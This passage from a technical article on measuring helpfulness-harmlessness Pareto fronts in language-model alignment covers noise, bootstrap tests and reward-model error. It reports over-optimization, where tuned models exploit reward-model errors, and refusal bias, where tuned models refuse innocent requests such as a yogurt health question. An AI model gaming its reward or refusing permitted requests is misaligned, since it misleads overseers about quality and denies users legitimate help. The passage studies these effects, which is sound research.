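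The chance of selecting the wrong set of points for the front grows with the number of pairs of models that have close scores. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), which is about choosing small neural networks, proves that the probability of selecting the wrong front is at most the sum of the probabilities of reversing each pair that matters. With a standard error of 0.045, two models that differ by 0.05 on the deciding reward swap places 21% of the time. For ten such pairs, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. If the difference is 0.2, the bound for ten pairs is under 1%.

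Selecting the best runs can also bend a curve inward. If a developer trains each single-reward model three times and keeps the run that scores best on its own reward, but trains the balanced model only once, the chord between the single-reward models is too high. With a seed effect of 0.05, this lowers the balanced model's gap from the chord by about 0.04 on average.

A convex hull joins the outermost points of a plot with straight lines and cannot bend inward, so it looks convex for any set of points. Only measured points inside the hull could show a dent in the front.

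### Noise raises hypervolume

Measurement errors also make hypervolume too high on average if the errors on the two rewards are independent. At any given level of the second reward, the width of the dominated region is the highest first reward among the models that reach that level. The expected maximum of several noisy numbers is at least as large as the maximum of their true values, so errors in the first reward tend to widen the region. The same holds with the rewards exchanged.

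Two models with identical true scores of (0.5, 0.5) have a true hypervolume of 0.25. With a standard error of 0.045 on each coordinate, their measured hypervolume averages 0.275, which is 10% too high. The measured hypervolume of a single model would be unbiased. The bias grows when a method plots more points, places them closer together, or is tested on fewer prompts.

According to *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026), hypervolume reaches its maximum at the true front if the reference point is worse than every point on that front. Any measured value above this maximum must come from error. *Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets* (2025) acknowledges that its tests for non-dominance and hypervolume improvement become unreliable under noise, and all its experiments are noise-free.

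Branke shows that noise can make a set of solutions look better even though the solutions have not changed. He adds random errors of increasing size to their true scores. R2, a common metric, measures how well the best solution in the set serves each of many users with different weights, and lower values are better. When the errors grow from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 improves from 12.7 to 7.1. Branke's corrected version lets each user choose by the noisy scores, then counts the true score of the chosen solution. It worsens from 13.0 to 13.4. For IGD+, a distance-based metric, the standard version improves by 34% while the corrected version worsens by 29%.

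The correction matters for linear weights because users with linear preferences only choose points that appear to lie on the convex hull. In Branke's example, only four of the measured solutions do. The users miss a good solution that measured badly and pick others that are worse than they look. This loss occurs even when the front is perfectly convex.

Researchers can avoid the bias on artificial problems, where noiseless scores are available. *RaMMOBO* (2026) computes hypervolume from the noiseless scores of the points it tested, then plots the mean over seeds with a band of one standard error. Language models have no noiseless scores, and *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) points out that noisy observations alone cannot give the true front over the points already tested. But a developer can come close by choosing the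 non-dominated models on one half of the prompts and scoring them on the other half. A model's luck on the first half does not carry over to the second, but luck in its training run affects its scores on both.

### What published fronts disclose

The table lists the number of test prompts behind several fronts from earlier sections. The last two columns assume a spread of 1 and separate prompts for each model, so studies that reuse the same prompts across models can detect smaller gaps than those listed.

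| Source | Test prompts | Standard error of a chord gap | Gap at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, pairs of rewards | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 640 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 200 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Erdogan | 100 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Mukherjee and colleagues plot averages over groups of prompts, so each of their points averages fewer than 200 prompts. The three-reward blends of Shi and colleagues lay within 0.05 of the plane through the single-reward models. If a response's weighted score has a standard deviation of one point and the test again used 2,000 prompts, each blend's distance from the plane has a standard error of about 0.026. Most of the blends are then within one standard error of the plane and the farthest is about two away, so the data are consistent with a flat front.

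Erdogan's largest gap of +0.11 is well below the 0.35 in the table, yet the curve bends steadily in one direction. Independent errors would not produce such a regular curve, but errors shared across the sweep could, because every model in it combines the same two parameter updates and the sample has only 100 prompts. A second set of prompts would show whether the bulge persists.

The language model experiment of Jiang and colleagues is one of the few with error bars. Their method's hypervolume was 4.03 ± 0.35, against 3.76 ± 0.31 for evenly spaced weights. The standard deviations are across ten batches of 64 prompts, with one training run per weight, so they reflect only the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Retraining with a new seed could shift either result further. If the batches are independent, the lead is about 1.8 standard errors. The prompts also came from the training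 split of the dataset, so both methods' scores may be inflated.

The ratio between the longest and shortest steps along Jiang and colleagues' front was 2.93 ± 5.35. The ratio cannot be below 1, so a spread this wide means one or two batches had very large values. They attribute the spread to the small batches, in which a single unusually short or long step changes the ratio greatly.

*One Model for All* gives neither the number of test prompts nor the number of seeds for its language model fronts, and it reports each hypervolume as a single number. One figure does show the standard deviation of the rewards as the size of each point. The paper also prints p-values next to its Kendall's tau scores, but these test only whether the points could be in the right order by chance, not how accurately they were measured. A perfect order always gives a p-value of 2/11!, or 0.00000005, for eleven points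 and 0.017 for five. The separate runs have a much larger p-value than the conditioned model, despite the same perfect tau, because they cover only five weightings. The paper used five seeds only for a task outside language modeling, in which an agent collects fruit with six nutrients.

The conditioned model of Zhong and colleagues beat interpolation with all three seeds, which would happen one time in eight if the methods were equally good. Repeated wins support ranking one method above the other, but testing the shape of the front requires the chord gap for each seed. Tan and colleagues report standard deviations, which readers would have to divide by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error of a plotted average.

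### A test for a dent

A researcher can test for a dent in the front with three models, two tuned for a single reward each and one for a balance of both. Before training, the researcher fixes the balanced model's reward weights, so that nobody can search the curve for its lowest point later, and picks the smallest gap that matters. A gap of −0.05 is a reasonable choice. At that gap, sending half of the prompts to each single-reward model instead of using the balanced model would gain a user 2.5% of the front's range on each reward, which few users would notice.

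All models then answer the same new prompts, none of which were used for training or choosing checkpoints. The researcher computes a confidence interval for the gap with a *paired bootstrap*. Each repetition draws as many prompts as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed. It keeps all the models' scores on a drawn prompt together, recomputes the six averages, rescales them and calculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Because each repetition also recomputes the averages of the single-reward models, the interval includes the uncertainty in the chord. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) takes a similar view of noisy comparisons, in which one solution dominates another only with some probability.

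An interval calculated from the prompts alone applies to only one set of trained models. To include training variance, the researcher repeats all three runs with new seeds and calculates a gap for each set of three. Resampling a handful of seeds understates the standard error, by about 18% with three seeds, so it is safer to use the average gap and its standard error with a t-distribution. The 95% interval then extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average with three seeds and 2.8 with five. If all the sets answer the same prompts, an unusual prompt sample shifts every gap together, so the prompt error has to be added.

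The front has a dent that matters at those weights if the whole interval lies below −0.05, and no such dent if the whole interval lies above it. An interval that contains −0.05 is inconclusive, and the usual mistake is to report it as a convex front. Ruling out a dent takes as much data as finding one. For a front that is truly straight, with separate prompts and a spread of 1, the test needs about 9,700 prompts to rule out a dent of 0.05 80% of the time, before allowing for seeds.

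## How reward-model error distorts the shape

More prompts and training seeds make a measured front more precise, but its axes still show reward-model scores, not human judgment. Many studies also score a front with the same reward models they tuned against. This can hide *over-optimization*, in which further tuning keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Shi and colleagues, who plotted scores from off-the-shelf reward models, warned that for this reason higher rewards are not a complete argument for a new method, and they printed sample answers as a check.

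### Errors that tuning selects for

Suppose a reward model scores each response at its true quality plus an error, which is positive as often as negative. If nobody has tuned a model on these scores, the errors almost cancel over a large test set.

Tuning stops the reward model's errors from canceling, because it favors responses that the reward model overrates. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The kept response then scores 2.5 points above the mean on average, and half of that gain is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that, for independent normal quality and error, the gain divides between the two in proportion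 to their variances. Scoring the response again doesn't remove the error, because the reward model gives it the same score every time. A model tuned on such responses learns to write more of them, so the errors don't cancel on new prompts either.

Reward-model error can bend a straight front. Suppose the true helpfulness and harmlessness scores are (1, 0) for the helpful model, (0.5, 0.5) for the balanced one and (0, 1) for the harmless one. Suppose also that the reward model overstates each score by 0.2w², where w is the model's weight on that reward. The error is then 0.2 for each single-reward model on its own reward and 0.05 for the balanced model on both, so the measured points are (1.2, 0), (0.55, 0.55) and (0, 1.2). Rescaling the endpoints to (1, 0) and (0, 1) puts the balanced model at (0.458, 0.458), a chord gap of −0.08. The dent does not exist in the true scores, and a larger test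 set would only measure it more precisely.

The sign of the false gap depends on how fast the error grows with the weight.

| Error grows with | Error on each balanced score | Balanced model after rescaling | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the weight | 0.14 | 0.53 | +0.07 |
| The weight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Square of the weight | 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.08 |

Normally distributed errors belong in the middle row. Under the tilt formulas, their average rises in proportion to the weight, so the front gets longer but stays straight.

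Errors behave differently when the reward model overrates a specific habit, such as using a certain stock phrase. Tuning then spreads the phrase in the same way as the yes/no qualities in the earlier example. If the phrase is rare in the reference model's answers, half the weight adds far less than half the uses that the full weight adds, so the error grows faster than the weight and the front gets a false dent. If the phrase is already common, half the weight adds more than half the uses, which produces a false bulge.

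### How far scores and quality part ways

Measuring over-optimization with human judges is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores.

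"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the gain in gold score with simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain is a·d − b·d² for best-of-n sampling and a·d − b·d·log d for reinforcement learning. The constants a and b differ between the two methods.

Gao and colleagues optimized one reward at a time, but their best-of-n formula can be used to estimate how over-optimization would affect a front. The estimate assumes that each reward follows the formula separately, that the distance d that tuning covers on a reward is proportional to that reward's weight, and that proxy scores rise linearly with d, which was only roughly true in their experiments. Under these assumptions, the measured front is straight. If each single-reward model stops exactly at its gold peak, the balanced model covers half the distance on each reward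 and keeps three quarters of the peak gain. The true front therefore has a chord gap of +0.5, which does not appear in the proxy scores.

Further tuning makes the mismatch worse. If the single-reward models go 50% past the peak, they keep 0.75 of the peak gain on their own reward, while the balanced model gets 0.94 of it on both. The balanced model is then better than the other two on both qualities, so there is no trade-off among the three, although the proxy scores still show a straight front.

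Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization, so equal KL is a fair basis for comparison only between models tuned by the same method. Within reinforcement learning, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended on the KL divergence that the policy had reached, whatever the size of the penalty, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

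They found no clean rule for how over-optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization. With 10,000 comparisons, this happens at a KL of 9.9 if p is 1, but at 3.0 if p is 0.001.

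Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they varied the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. These peaks rose in line with the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of their variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Reweighting the responses by the tilt formula instead of using best-of-n sampling gave similar results.

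More data therefore extends the useful range slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only 37%. If a developer has far less data for harmlessness than for helpfulness, a sweep at one β may over-optimize the harmless end first. In the worked example, an error at only one end of the front would give a false gap of −0.04 instead of −0.08.

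Some errors remain however much data there is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by overfitting a reward model to its data from errors that arise because the model can't represent the preferences. It also questions whether the people who label the data want the same things as the eventual users. Experiments with a gold model can't detect a mismatch between labelers and users, because the gold model defines what counts as good.

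### Biases toward length and refusal

When two reward models have the same bias, their scores agree more than the underlying qualities do. A bias toward length is the best-known example. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that a reward model can learn from its training data that longer answers are better and then apply the rule to lengths where it no longer holds. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tries to imitate a gold model's scores with a reward built from plain features, including length.

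Suppose two qualities are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and both reward models add the same bonus for length, with a variance of 0.5. The correlation between the scores is then 0.33, so the objectives look partly aligned. The reward weights sum to one, so the length bonus always counts in full. If everything is normally distributed, tuning lengthens the answers by the same amount at every weight and adds 0.5/β to both scores. The front moves outward without changing shape, and hypervolume rises although the added length improves neither quality. A shared bias like this may partly explain why the tuned model of Zhong and colleagues improved on both rewards at every weighting.

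If one reward model favors long answers and the other favors short ones, the correlation falls to −0.33. The two bonuses cancel when the models are weighted equally and are strongest at the ends of the front, so the front becomes twice as long. Half of that length comes only from the trade-off between long and short answers.

This probably affects fronts between humor and helpfulness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model that takes the reward weights in its prompt, and they focus training on the weights where it currently does worst. Their humor score comes from a classifier that gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, while their helpfulness score is higher for thorough ones. On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, the two scores ranked pairs of responses in the same order only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected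 of unrelated scores. Repeating the comparison on answers of equal length would show how much of this conflict comes from length.

A reward model biased toward refusal can create a trade-off on prompts that have none. Suppose half of the prompts are risky and half are innocent. Helpfulness is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. True harmlessness is 0 for complying with a risky request and 1 otherwise. The average (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores are (1, 0.5) for a model that always complies, (0, 1) for one that always refuses, and (0.5, 1) for one that refuses only the risky requests. Refusing everything is therefore less helpful than refusing only the risky requests and no more harmless.

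Now suppose the harmlessness reward model gives 1 to every refusal and 0 to every other answer. The same three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which lie on a straight front. Along half of that front, the harmlessness score rises only because the models refuse more innocent requests.

Lee and colleagues found this bias in the harmlessness reward model they used for training. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations, their tuned models refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt when the weight on harmlessness was high. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, while a second harmlessness model penalized them.

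The bias may also inflate the measured conflict between the two objectives. For the untuned model's responses, the correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness scores was nearly the same on HH-RLHF (−0.65) and BeaverTails (−0.66), even though the real conflict should be weaker on HH-RLHF because it contains more innocent requests.

### Scoring the same answers with other models

Lee and colleagues found the problem when they rescored each method's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models that none of the methods had trained on. Their own method still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front for RiC, which puts target scores in the prompt, fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC fitting the reward models it trained on rather than the qualities those models are meant to measure.

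The new scores also changed the shape of the HH-RLHF fronts. The half with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both rewards, so the curve turned back on itself, which makes a chord drawn from the old harmless end misleading. For example, if the new scores were (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.4), the balanced model would beat the harmless one on both rewards, but the formula would give a chord gap of +0.75. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test, because refusing is usually the right response in that dataset. They show the fronts only as plots, so readers can't compare chord gaps between the two sets of scores.

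Other studies use a strong language model as the judge. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO, 2025) scores its models with the reward and cost models from training, and also has GPT-4o judge their helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing the judge can remove a method's lead, as happened to DPA when GPT-4-turbo was the judge.

Researchers could test the shape of a front without generating new answers by scoring the existing answers of the helpful, balanced and harmless models with a second pair of reward models and recalculating the chord gap. If no rescaled average is off by more than e, the gap is off by at most about 4e, so a gap of −0.10 would stay negative with errors smaller than about 0.025 per average. Agreement between two sets of reward models is weaker evidence if they were trained on similar data, since they may share biases.

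### Changes of scale

Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the chord gap, because the rescaling cancels both changes. Gao and colleagues shifted their reward models' scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which would not change the shape of any front.

Transformations that stretch some parts of a reward's scale more than others can change the front's shape. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table below gives all of a model's responses the same score on a given reward. The balanced model has the same score on both rewards. A *sigmoid* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a floor raises every score below a set minimum to that minimum.

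| Scale | Single-reward models | Balanced model | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (0, −4) and (−4, 0) | −1.8 | +0.10 |
| Raw × 5 + 20 | (20, 0) and (0, 20) | 11 | +0.10 |
| Raw, with a floor at −2 | (0, −2) and (−2, 0) | −1.8 | −0.80 |
| Sigmoid of raw | (0.50, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.50) | 0.14 | −0.49 |
| Sigmoid of raw + 4 | (0.98, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.98) | 0.90 | +0.66 |

The last two rows differ only by a constant of 4, which doesn't change the front's shape in raw rewards. Below zero, the sigmoid gets steeper as the score rises, which turns the bulge into a dent. Above zero, it flattens, which exaggerates the bulge. The same applies to win rates, because in the usual preference model the chance of beating a fixed opponent is a sigmoid of the difference in reward.

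If a study applies the sigmoid to each response's reward and then averages, the coin-flip argument still holds, so the best attainable front of sigmoid scores is convex. But developers usually tune their models for raw rewards, and those models may not lie on that front.

Elo ratings are worse, because they transform the average itself. Against a fixed opponent, a win rate of p corresponds to an Elo advantage of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the helpful model wins 95% of comparisons on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, the harmless model does the reverse, and the balanced model wins 75% on both. The balanced model's chord gap is +0.11 in win rates. In Elo, the three models score (512, 0), (0, 512) and (191, 191), so the gap is −0.25. A policy that picks the helpful or harmless model by coin flip wins 72.5% on each quality, which puts it on the win-rate chord. Its Elo is 168 on each,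 below the midpoint of 256, so a front that is straight in win rates curves inward in Elo.

Non-linear scales do no harm if they affect only the choice of weights. Lee and colleagues convert rewards into smoothed ranks to decide which weights to train next, but they train the model on the weighted sum of the raw rewards.

### What theory guarantees for learned objectives

*Learning Where to Steer*, on optimization with generative models, bounds how well a sweep over weights recovers the front, and the bound includes the error in its learned objectives. This error term grows smoothly as the method steers further from its model's training data. Steering less therefore limits the error, though it may also shorten the front.

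Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study what a learner can recover from comparisons without separate labels for each objective. For each pair, a person can prefer either option, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. From these answers, the learner infers several rewards at once.

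Even when the learner matches the person's labels exactly, these comparisons determine only the sum of the objectives, not how far the objectives differ. With two objectives, the learned rewards can be blends of the true ones, with the amount of blending set by an unknown factor c between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5, the learned helpfulness is three quarters true helpfulness and one quarter true harmlessness, and the learned harmlessness is the reverse. Sweeping the learned weights from 0 to 1 then covers only the true weights from 0.25 to 0.75.

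Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, every policy found by such a sweep also maximizes some weighted sum of the true rewards. The learned front is therefore part of the true front. It always includes the policy that is best at equal weights, but it may not reach the ends of the true front.

This also changes the size of the chord gap. On a quarter-circle true front, the gap at equal weights is +0.41. If c is 0.5, the shortened front has a gap of +0.24 in true rewards and +0.47 in learned rewards. The sign stays the same because the learned rewards are linear blends of the true ones, and linear blends keep straight lines straight.

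The guarantees are weaker with three objectives, because the learned rewards can also be rotated versions of the true ones. The policies for equal and nearly equal weights are still correct. When the weights are far from equal, some other policy could beat the recovered one on all three true rewards, by up to a quarter of the largest reward's range when c is 1. This can't happen when c is 0.5 or less, but the sweep then covers less of the front.

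These results assume that the learner has found the exact probabilities behind the person's labels. Drago and colleagues bound the error in these probabilities when data is finite. The bound shrinks as the data grows if training finds the best fit. If training stops at a local optimum instead, the bound includes an extra term that more data does not remove. That term is proportional to how often the person calls two options incomparable, so the guarantee is weakest where the objectives conflict most.
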